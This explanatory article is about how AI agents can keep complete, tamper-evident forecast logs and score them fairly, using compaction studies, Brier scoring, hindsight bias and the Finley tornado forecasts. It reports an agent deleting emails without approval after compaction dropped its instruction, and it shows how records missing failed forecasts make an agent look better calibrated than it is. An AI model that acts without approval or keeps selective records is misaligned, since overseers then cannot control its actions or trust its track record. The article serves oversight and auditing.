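# How AI agents can keep honest and complete records of their own predictions

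## What a prediction record is, and why an agent's memory is not one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a search or placing an order, and other software carries them out. Some agents work on one assignment for weeks or months, and much of what they do depends on predictions. An agent that buys parts for a factory has to judge whether a supplier will deliver on time before deciding whether to place a second order elsewhere. A prediction record, or forecast log, is a dated list of such predictions. Each entry holds the probability the agent gave, any later revisions, the outcome and a score, and the agent adds entries without overwriting old ones.

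Long-running agents usually have a memory, text that the agent or its software saved because it looked useful for later work. A memory can be very useful for that work and still not show how often the agent was right.

### The parts of a long-running agent

The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while the agent works, so a mistake on Tuesday does not change the model that runs on Wednesday. Only the text given to the model changes. This text is called the context, and its size is limited. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) puts the limit at 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for most models in spring 2026 and perhaps a million for the largest. Twenty academic papers of roughly 10,000 tokens each would fill the smaller context before the model had written anything.

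The harness is the software around the model that calls it, runs the tools and usually writes down what happened. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness sends the accumulated history back with every call. A memory store is a set of files or a database outside the model that later sessions can read. It can hold far more than the context can, so a retrieval step chooses which entries the model sees. A common retrieval method converts the current task and every stored entry into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then returns the few entries closest to the task.

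*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory systems, divides their work into three operations: condensing the conversation, storing the result, and fetching a few items for a new query. The model acts only on the fetched items.

### Working from a digest

When the context fills up, the harness shortens it, which is called compaction. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the result as a "high-fidelity summary" that lets the agent carry on. In Waites's implementation, a second program monitors the token count. When the count passes a threshold, the program pauses the agent, copies out the context, has a language model summarise it, replaces the original with the summary and lets the agent resume. Most harnesses compact at 90 to 95% of the limit, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026),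 but *Slipstream* (2026), which proposes a way to validate such summaries, describes systems that compact well before the context is full.

After compaction, the agent works from its own summary of its past, and it may not know that it is doing so. Waites set the threshold to zero, so that a single message triggered compaction, and then asked the agent whether its context had been compacted. The agent said no. It could describe the summary accurately, but said it was a briefing that the system had supplied at the start. Adding a line with the number of compactions so far was enough to correct the answer. An agent that sees this line has a reason to be careful, but still doesn't know what information was lost. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that a reader who has only the summary cannot detect its errors.

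Summaries can omit a lot. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild command-line programs under three rules against cheating: no copying of the original, no internet, and no version that derives from or wraps the original. The rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary starts from the one before, so a rule that has been dropped does not come back. Results varied widely by model; GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model tested, omitted 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

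When compaction drops an instruction, an agent can act against the user's wishes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the instruction was missing from the summary.

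Both experiments concern instructions, but forecasts seem at least as vulnerable to summarising. Zahn and Chana argue in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) that summarising discards specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions first and keeps the general drift, and a forecast consists mostly of a number, a date and some exceptions. However, Salle and colleagues found that earlier and more frequent compaction barely changed task scores for the two models with million-token contexts that compacted regularly. They attribute this largely to progress saved in files the agent could reread. A forecast saved in a file also survives compaction, but the agent still has to open the file, and merely saving the whole earlier history to disk brought no gain over an ordinary summary.

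### What makes a prediction checkable

Suppose the purchasing agent writes in its notes that a supplier called Halden "should get us the bearings in time". Nobody can mark this right or wrong, because "in time" might mean by the contract date or before the production line runs out, and "the bearings" might mean all of them or enough for a week. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, which sells forecasting agents, gives the similar example of "Will Waymo expand to London?". A robotaxi firm's expansion could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these happen months apart.

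The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, recommend a test that they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. The bearings claim might pass if it were written like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Halden delivers all 4,000 bearings of order 1187 to the company's warehouse |
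| Probability | 80% |
| Deadline | 20 March 2026, 17:00 UTC |
| Resolution criteria | Yes if the warehouse register shows at least 4,000 accepted units by the deadline. A partial delivery counts as No. If the company cancels the order, the forecast is void. If the register is unavailable, the carrier's signed delivery note decides. |
| Time of writing | 2 March 2026, 09:40 UTC |

Without a deadline, an agent can always excuse a wrong prediction by saying the event hasn't happened yet. The criteria specify which document will determine whether the prediction was correct, and what to do if that document is missing. The time of writing distinguishes a forecast from a later recollection of one, which tends to shift towards the known outcome.

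Entries like this are hard to write. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had agents turn rough ideas into 14,073 precise questions. Only 1,499 remained after automated checks for quality, ambiguity and resolvability and the removal of duplicates. Some questions were rejected because they were dull, so the drop doesn't measure vagueness alone. An agent can also copy good criteria and later spoil them by paraphrasing. FutureSearch advises its users to pass criteria on word for word, because a summary drops the details that decide close cases.

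### The Brier score and calibration

Once outcomes are in, the usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability in forecast $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose the agent gave an 80% chance that the bearings would arrive on time and a 70% chance that the steel price would stay below a limit. The bearings came late, but the price did stay below the limit. The squared errors are $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ and $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$, and their average is 0.365. An agent that answered 50% to both would have scored 0.25.

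The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), using a slightly different formula. He added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly double the modern ones. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating anything other than their honest probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

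Calibration is a different measure. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by probability and found that rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more. Those forecasters could have improved just by adjusting their probabilities to match how often it rained. Good calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated and still tell people nothing specific about tomorrow.

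Neither measure is reliable with only a handful of forecasts. With twenty forecasts at 70%, chance alone typically moves the observed frequency about ten percentage points away from 70%, so an agent needs a long record with as few missing entries as possible.

### Five points at which a forecast can fail

Suppose Halden delivers late. The failed prediction should make the agent more careful about the next order, but the agent can lose track of it at any of five points.

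The agent may never write the forecast down. It reasons that Halden will probably deliver and skips the backup order. The 80% estimate appears only in its working text, and the next summary reads "ordered bearings from Halden". Memory software can cause the same omission. Mem0, one of the four systems that Garg and colleagues tested, relies on a model to save facts through separate tool calls, and with long passages the model made too few calls to save everything.

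An entry that is too vague causes harm that is harder to notice. If the note is "Halden is usually reliable", a delivery six days late neither confirms nor refutes it. The entry may be vague even when the information behind it was exact. In one of the MemFail cases, the original text said that a character begins a certain project only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored version kept the project and a motivation chart but left out the threshold. When asked about a day at 5 out of 10, the model hedged, but the correct answer was no.

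Good memory design and good record-keeping conflict over whether to alter old entries. On 12 March Halden warns of a delay, and the agent changes its forecast from 80% to 35%. Both numbers were reasonable when the agent wrote them. But if the new one replaces the old one, the log shows an agent that expected trouble, and nobody can see that it turned down a backup order when its forecast was 80%. A forecast log therefore needs to keep the outdated number. For agent memory, by contrast, Garg and colleagues treat a failure to overwrite outdated facts as an error, which is sensible for facts like a user's food preferences, and Mem0 has explicit update and delete operations for this purpose.

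Then somebody has to grade the forecast. By the deadline, 3,100 of the 4,000 bearings have arrived, which is a No under the criteria. But the agent finds an email from Halden with the subject "Your order has been delivered" and marks a Yes. Even fairly careful automatic grading goes wrong at a noticeable rate. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of one agent to resolve questions, with a different model to break ties. An expert who resolved 100 of the questions by hand found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions that the system should have declared void. On Metaculus, only administrators resolve questions, never the people who wrote them, which is a safeguard that an agent grading itself lacks.

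Finally, the agent may fail to retrieve an entry that is correct and correctly graded. In June, the agent considers ordering gaskets from Halden. Retrieval returns the five entries closest to "gaskets from Halden", which are a price list, a contract and three emails. The bearings forecast ranks ninth, so the agent doesn't see it. In the MemFail tests, fetching more entries helped where retrieval was the weak point but did little where the stored version had already lost the detail. Storing every conversation word for word prevented that kind of loss but made it harder to find all the entries relevant to a question.

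### Forecasts and lessons

Many agents deal with the retrieval problem by storing lessons. A lesson is a short piece of advice, such as "Halden delivers late; order two weeks early", that a model writes from past experience and reads before later tasks. It fits in the context and may well improve the next order.

The lesson does not replace the forecast log. It contains no probability, so nobody can score it, and it does not show whether it rests on one late delivery or on nine out of ten. If the agent writes lessons mainly after things go wrong, on-time deliveries go unrecorded. An agent can derive lessons from the log and revise them as more results come in, but it cannot rebuild the log from the lessons. It makes sense to keep both, preferably with each lesson pointing to the log entries behind it.

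### Integrity and completeness

A record has integrity if its entries have not changed since they were written, and it is complete if it contains everything that belongs in it. Software is good at protecting integrity. In a hash chain, each entry carries a short fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry invalidates every later fingerprint.

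The chain does not protect against missing entries. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues an authorized refund of 450 dollars just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the chain is shorter but still passes its check. Shaw reproduced this in a control experiment, using a database that confirmed writes before they reached the disk. Seven decisions were lost over five runs, and every chain still verified. Waiting for the disk before answering prevented such losses in 70 runs with 13 kinds of injected fault. This protects forecasts the agent has submitted, but it cannot help if the agent never submits one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals for a similar reason.

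*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of this using two histories with identical logs, in one of which the agent also did something it left out. Anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases, so nobody can establish from the log alone, even if it is signed, that nothing is missing. Auditors handle this problem by starting from an independent source and checking that its items appear in the books. For the purchasing agent, that source could be the company's order system. If every order above 5,000 euros requires a forecast, somebody can match those orders against the log entries. This check would still miss forecasts behind decisions *not* to order, including the one behind the skipped backup order.

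Missing entries do the most harm when they are mostly failed forecasts. Suppose an agent makes twenty forecasts at 80% and twelve come true. Its real success rate is 60% and its Brier score is 0.28. If five of the eight failed forecasts are left out, the record shows twelve successes out of fifteen, or 80%, and a Brier score of 0.16. The agent then looks perfectly calibrated, even though every remaining entry is genuine and unaltered.

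### What this means for users

People who work with an agent often have little besides its stated confidence to help them judge whether a prediction is likely to be right. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that forecasters built on language models often have calibration problems. People therefore need to see an agent's track record to know how much to trust it when it says "80%".

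The manager who oversees the purchasing agent can buy a backup order for 2,000 euros. Without one, a late delivery stops the line and costs 7,000 euros. If deliveries that the agent rates 80% likely to be on time do arrive on time 80% of the time, the expected loss from going without a backup is 1,400 euros, and the manager should save the money. If only 60% arrive on time, the expected loss is 2,800 euros, and the backup is worth buying. With the five misses gone from the record, the manager finds an 80% on-time rate in the agent's history and wrongly decides against the backup.

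## Forecasts reconstructed after the outcome is known

Suppose the purchasing agent never logged its bearings forecast, and in April the manager asks how likely it had thought an on-time delivery was. The agent will probably give a number, but by then it can read the delivery records, so the number may reflect the late delivery more than anything it estimated in March. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for half a century. They call it hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was.

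### What people recall of their own predictions

In February 1972, just before President Nixon flew to China, students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimated the chances of fifteen possible results of the trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Students there and at the University of the Negev did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union that May. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1975, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) describe returning to the classes without having told the students they would. They asked for the same probabilities again, two weeks later for some students and several months later for others. They asked students who had forgotten a number to give the one they would have given before the trip. On a final form, they also asked which of the events had taken place, since students often disagreed about this.

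The main analysis covers 116 students. About three quarters of them remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Only 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened, which could easily be chance. The bias also seemed to grow with time. For events they believed had happened, 67% of students showed it after two weeks and 84% after several months, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

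To show the size of the shift, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the median recalled probability for each original probability $p$, in percent:

$$\text{recalled} = 54 + 0.37\,p \quad \text{(event believed to have happened)}$$

$$\text{recalled} = 7 + 0.63\,p \quad \text{(event believed not to have happened)}$$

When people recalled a 20% forecast of something that happened, the median figure they gave was 61%. For an 80% forecast of something that didn't happen, it was 57%. An agent that made exactly these two forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.64. Scoring the recalled numbers instead would give 0.24, slightly better than answering 50% every time. Some of the medians rest on five judgements or fewer, so this is a rough illustration, but a shift of this kind would hide most of the error in the original forecasts.

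A forecast reconstructed after the outcome is known would also teach the wrong lesson. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance, was surprised when it happened, and later remembers having said 50%. The forecaster resolves to prepare better for events with a 50% chance, and is surprised again by the next 30% event. In the students' original forecasts, 10% of the events they had called impossible happened, at least in their own view, but hardly any of the events they later remembered putting below 30% had happened.

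Raising a probability after an event is sometimes correct. If Halden delivers late, the agent should assign a higher probability to Halden being late next time. But that is a new forecast about a new order, and it doesn't show what the agent thought on 2 March.

Fischhoff and Beyth found little sign that stating a forecast had helped students to reconstruct it later. They also asked 64 students who had made no predictions to say what they would have predicted, and these answers leaned towards the outcome in much the same way as those of the students who had made forecasts.

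Later work supports the basic finding. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a count of more than 800 articles on hindsight bias and reports that researchers have found it across age groups and cultures. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had people judge the same scenarios three times and found the bias within individuals. When they reversed the usual order and asked for a judgement in hindsight before one in foresight, the probabilities people gave fell, so a known outcome does not completely determine people's answers.

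### A choice that was never made

Unlike a person who has forgotten a forecast, a language model may never have held one. Shkolnikov (2026) showed this in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* with a guessing game, using two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The model saw ten numbered options and an instruction to "secretly choose" one, keep it hidden and reply only "DONE". Later it had to reveal its choice.

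The model had not yet chosen an answer when it reached the word "DONE". With fixed weights, the state of such a model depends only on the text it has processed, and up to that word the text was the same in every run. The model was therefore in the same state at that point whether the run ended with "7" or "3". The difference arose when the software sampled the final answer, and the answers were spread over all ten options.

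Shkolnikov then repeated the game with one extra line in the context, stating that the secret choice was, for example, number 8. The models gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to the stated option. When Shkolnikov asked for the value behind the number rather than the number, both models got it right in all 160 cases. In another variant, the software sampled a choice and left it in the conversation, and the models' later answers followed it about 99% of the time. So the models could stick to a secret choice if it was written somewhere in the text.

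The same was true of reasons. The model reported the reason for a choice if the context contained it, but when the context contained only the choice, the model produced an explanation that fitted the choice but had played no part in it.

When a model has not made a choice, asking about it repeatedly can make it look as if the choice is changing. In one series of questions, a model with no written choice answered 3, 7, 1 and 8. Luo and colleagues had earlier seen similar changes in a guessing game and concluded that the model's belief about its secret was drifting. Shkolnikov argues that the model had no belief to drift, and the drift fell to almost nothing when the choice was in the context.

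Unless a forecast survives in some text that the agent can reach, "what I predicted" is a new output, and the model has no way to compare it with the old one. This is true even if the agent wrote the forecast in its working text and compaction later removed it. A forecast is less arbitrary than a number in a guessing game, so given the same evidence about Halden, a model might well produce something near 80% every time, and a reconstruction would then be close to the original. But in April the evidence is different, because the context or the memory store now contains the delivery.

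### How far a known outcome moves a model

The error in a reconstructed forecast depends on how strongly knowing the outcome shifts it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, reran eight studies of human judgement on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. In the study of hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility, the models showed much larger effects than people do, according to Nakayashiki's summary in *Lessons from Luck* (2026). These models are now very old. Matsuura and colleagues (2026), also cited by Nakayashiki, found that models' clinical judgements shifted when the models were given a patient's complete timeline, including later events.

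The most careful recent test, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), points the other way. It registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance and used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one condition, the model estimated how likely an outcome was. In another, the model was told that the outcome had happened and asked to disregard this and reconstruct a prediction from the situation alone. Each request was a separate call, so the model could not see its earlier answer. If models behaved like the students of 1972, the reconstructed estimates would be higher than those made without knowing the outcome.

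All four configurations that reached the formal test (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings) gave lower forecasts when they were told the outcome and instructed to ignore it. The average drop was at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Jhang does not identify the cause. Overcorrection seems a natural guess, because without the instruction to ignore the outcome, Sonnet's forecasts rose by 3.9 points and those of Flash, at its higher setting, by 0.9.

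These results do not show that current models can safely fill gaps in a log. An average shift of two points can include much larger errors on individual forecasts, and a Brier score is calculated from individual forecasts. The size of the shift also depended on one sentence in the prompt, so two harnesses could reconstruct different histories for the same agent. Jhang's models learned the outcome from a brief statement, whereas an agent may have read thirty emails about a late delivery before anyone asks what it originally predicted.

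Those emails can also distort an agent's account of what it knew at the time, because a summary written afterwards tends to contain the facts that turned out to matter. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measures a similar effect in tests of medical AI, which often use case descriptions written after the diagnosis was known. The study compared how models did on these descriptions and on the structured record from the time the patient presented. Even when the record was rewritten as a narrative to rule out differences in style, five models did better on the later descriptions, by 13 points for one kind of text and 19 for another. The study treats these figures as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. Deleting disease names does not fully remove the problem, because other words in the text also hint at the diagnosis.

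*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) audits medical decisions step by step, and an auditor who suspects that an agent wrote an entry late could borrow its method. A separate check uses both the evidence available at each step and the evidence that came later. It flags facts that appear nowhere in the record, test results that existed but had not yet been released, and decisions that explicitly rely on later evidence. In the bearings case, this method would easily catch a reason dated 2 March that mentions Halden's warning of 12 March. It would probably miss a reason that cites Halden's one late delivery in 2024 but leaves out eleven punctual ones.

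### Outcomes that are already in the weights

Removing every trace of the outcome from the context is not enough if the model learned the outcome in training. Researchers who test forecasting methods on past events know this problem well. When they show a model an old headline and ask what will happen next, the model may repeat something it read in training.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure this by asking about the outcome and leaving out all the evidence. Their prompt names a company and a date and asks whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They don't need the answer itself, only the probabilities the model gives to the three words, which they combine into a "lookahead propensity":

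$$\text{LAP} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$$

A value near 1 means that the model commits to a direction without seeing any news, and a value near 0 means that it abstains. On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan of 765 million dollars to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Given only the company and the date of the rise, Llama 3.3 70B put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". If a researcher shows this model the loan headline and asks for a forecast, they cannot tell whether the answer comes from reasoning about the news or from memory of the price rise.

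Across many companies, the average propensity was clearly above zero for the years covered by the model's training data, which ended in December 2023, and then dropped to almost zero. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the memories improved the apparent forecasts. In the training period, when the model rated a headline one step higher, the next day's return was 0.21% higher on average. Where the propensity was one standard deviation higher, this difference grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. The extra accuracy disappeared for news from 2024. In a similar test, where the model predicted companies' investment from earnings calls, the corresponding increase was about 12%.

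Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, told models to use only information from before a cutoff date for tasks such as predicting stocks, but the answers still often drew on later events. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) estimates this leakage by splitting the written reasons for a backdated forecast into separate claims, looking for claims that depend on later knowledge, and weighting those by how much they influenced the prediction. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) uses a more laborious method, training small models only on text up to a given year, such as 1999. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one of similar size gives an idea of how much the later text helps.

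A model's leaked knowledge of an outcome may also be wrong. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on about 1,300 prediction-market questions that had closed in 2023 and 2024. An answer scored 1 if the model recalled the right outcome with sound supporting facts, 0.5 if some of those facts were wrong, and 0 if it recalled the wrong outcome or none. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87, depending on the model and the subject. A backdated forecast may therefore lean towards the true result or towards a false one that the model misremembers, and readers can't tell which from the forecast number alone.

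The purchasing agent's Halden order is private and will not be in any training data, but the steel price may be. Suppose the agent failed to log a steel forecast in March, and in autumn the company moves it to a newer model trained on text up to June. That text may include the price, so the new model could reproduce it even with an empty context. A long-running agent is likely to change models at some point, so this problem could affect forecasts of events that happened after the old model's training data ended. The same problem applies to a new agent that adds practice forecasts on old events to its log to have a track record from the first day.

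### What the agent has to write beforehand

These results suggest a fairly strict division between the parts of a log entry.

| Part of the entry | When the agent may write it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, deadline and resolution criteria | Before the outcome | Nobody can grade the forecast, since later wording could fit the result |
| Probability | Before the outcome | Mark the entry "no forecast on file" and give it no score |
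| Revisions | When the agent changes its estimate | Leave the gap; do not estimate the path in between |
| Reasons and evidence considered | Together with the probability | Leave the field blank |
| Outcome and score | After the event or the deadline | Add them late, from the source that the criteria name |
| Explanation of a miss, lessons | After the outcome | Add them at any time, with their own date |

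Copying a forecast that was written down before the outcome was known is different from reconstructing one. If the agent told the manager "about 80%" in an email on 2 March, before the delivery, it can enter that figure with a link to the email. The entry should include both the date of the email and the date the entry was made.

Asking the agent what it *would* have predicted does no harm as long as the answer is left out of the score. Some forecasting systems build their memory from analyses written after the event, which may well improve later forecasts. These analyses can introduce outcome bias, however, if they turn a sound decision that ended badly into advice against repeating it. An entry marked "no forecast on file" is still useful. If the agent placed forty orders and logged thirty forecasts, the manager should see both figures, and adding ten plausible percentages later would hide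 the difference.

The harness, not the agent, should record when each forecast is written and compare that time with when the outcome first became available anywhere in the company's systems. If the warehouse register shows at 09:00 that a shipment of bearings has arrived, a forecast about that shipment logged at 09:20 should not count. Even if the agent had not opened the register, an email subject line or a search result could already have revealed the outcome.

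## Scoring a record: the 1884 tornado forecasts and later tournaments

An agent can write down every forecast in time and still end up with a misleading score. The classic example dates from 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of his attempt to forecast tornadoes. From March to May he had judged, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, whether conditions over the next 8 or 16 hours favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combines the results into one table:

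| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of forecasts that were correct, which was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could have done better by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Those forecasts would have been right on 2,752 of the 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%.

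### Baselines and skill scores

Gilbert's figure is a baseline, the result a forecaster could get without knowing anything about the particular case. A skill score shows how much of the distance between the baseline and a perfect result the forecaster covered:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{perfect result} - \text{baseline}}$$

Finley's skill score depends heavily on the baseline. Against a constant forecast of "no tornado", it is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. Someone who issued the same number of tornado forecasts but picked the occasions at random would be right only about 2,656 times, and against that baseline Finley's score is +0.36. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, uses the second baseline and reports a 36% improvement on chance.

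Counting correct answers also treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad, though few people in those districts would have seen them that way. Suppose each warning costs a district $c$ in precautions, which save $L$ if a tornado comes. Finley's 100 warnings cost $100c$ and saved $28L$, so they were worth having if $L$ was more than about 3.6 times $c$. The philosopher C. S. Peirce, who replied to Finley in the same year, gave a formula for the average profit per forecast. He also proposed a score that subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of tornadoes forecast. Finley had forecast 55% of the tornadoes and raised a false alarm in 2.6% of the cases without one, so his score is 0.52. Always answering "no" or always answering "yes" scores 0.

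The purchasing agent has the same problem as Finley if nearly all its suppliers are punctual. If 95% of deliveries arrive on time, an agent that always predicts punctual delivery is right 95% of the time but never gives the manager a reason to buy a backup. For probabilities, the usual baseline is a forecaster who states the long-run frequency every time, and the skill score is $1 - B/B_{\text{baseline}}$, where $B$ is the agent's Brier score. A forecaster who always says 95% gets a Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. An agent with a Brier score of 0.06 therefore has a skill score of −0.26, which means it did worse than the baseline, although 0.06 looks excellent on its own.

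Finley also doubted his record of outcomes, because he thought his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the area. He counted a tornado forecast as correct only if a funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district during the stated period. If a tornado went unreported, a correct warning would be scored as a false alarm, and a wrong "no tornado" forecast as a success.

### Why honest probabilities score best

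Finley had only two answers to choose from. Probabilities carry more information, but a badly chosen scoring rule can give a forecaster a reason to misstate them. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who gives a six on a fair die its true probability of 17% scores 0.72 on average under this rule, but one who says 5% scores 0.80.

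The Brier score removes the temptation. Suppose the agent believes that an event has probability $q$ and states $p$. If the event happens, the penalty is $(1-p)^2$, and if it doesn't, the penalty is $p^2$. The agent therefore expects a penalty of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the agent states. The squared term is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so exaggeration and excessive caution both make the expected score worse.

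The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability placed on what actually happened, so 0 is perfect and everything else is negative. Its expected value is $q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. The slope, $q/p - (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = q$, so this score is proper too. The two scores differ most in how they treat near-certainty. A wrong forecast at 99% gets a log score of −4.6, and a wrong forecast at 99.9% gets −6.9, but their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences. It also limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, since a wrong answer at 100% would score minus infinity.

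Under a log score, one very confident miss can affect the total more than dozens of ordinary forecasts, so leaving it out of the record can distort the score just as much. An agent that keeps its probabilities can calculate both scores later, so it doesn't have to choose one in advance.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

*Calibeating* (2022), a paper on how to outdo other forecasters, compares two perfectly calibrated people forecasting rain that falls every other day. One says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days and has a Brier score of 0, while the other says 50% every day and scores 0.25.

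Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, had found a way to split the Brier score that makes the difference visible. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that group $k$ contains $n_k$ forecasts at $p_k$, of which a share $\bar{o}_k$ came true. With $\bar{o}$ for the share that came true overall,

$$B = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

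The calibration term measures how far stated probabilities, such as 80%, are from how often the events actually happen. The resolution term measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and is unrelated to "resolving" a question by deciding its outcome. The uncertainty term depends only on the events.

Suppose the purchasing agent makes ten forecasts at 80%, of which six come true, and ten at 40%, of which two come true. Eight of the twenty events happened, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The agent's forecasts were 20 points too high in both groups, which gives a calibration term of 0.04. Events happened 60% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second, each 20 points from the overall 40%, so resolution is also 0.04. The Brier score is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.24, the same score the agent would have received by forecasting 40% every time.

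The forecasts do distinguish reliable deliveries from unreliable ones, though the manager might conclude that they are worthless. If the agent had said 60% and 20%, it would have scored 0.20. This kind of error is easy to correct if the record is complete enough to reveal it.

### What two missing forecasts do to a score

Six of the agent's ten forecasts at 80% came true. Each of those adds 0.04 to the total and each of the four misses adds 0.64, which gives a total of 2.80 and a Brier score of 0.28. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so the agent did worse on these forecasts than someone with no information. If two of the misses are left out of the record, the total falls to 1.52 over eight forecasts and the score falls to 0.19. Leaving out just one miss lowers the score to 0.24, which is already better than always saying 50%.

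The proof that the Brier score is proper doesn't apply when entries are missing, because it assumes that every forecast is scored, whatever the outcome. The agent would also correct its forecasts by too little. If it lowered its 80% forecasts to 75%, the success rate of the remaining eight entries, it would still be 15 points too confident.

If the manager knows that ten forecasts should exist and finds eight, she can at least calculate limits on the full score. Each missing entry would add between 0 and 1 to the total, so the full score lies between 0.15 and 0.35. Filling the gaps with a neutral 0.25 gives 0.20, which is still too favorable to an agent that lost its worst forecasts. Scoring each gap as 1 ensures that an agent gains nothing by losing a bad forecast, but it is harsh on an agent whose database crashed.

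### Easy questions and skipped questions

A complete record can still mislead if the questions in it were easy. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models the same 40 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in final Brier scores, and differences between models for 0.5%. On two other sets of questions, differences between models accounted for 3.2% and 7.5%. These small shares are imprecise because there were only seven models, but an agent that moves from hard questions to easy ones could still appear to improve without forecasting any better.

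Tournaments can avoid the problem by giving everyone the same questions. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains why this works. If $q$ is the event's real probability in the algebra above, then $q(1-q)$ is the same for every contestant and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The difference shows which forecaster was closer to the real probabilities, but it is much harder to establish how close the better one came.

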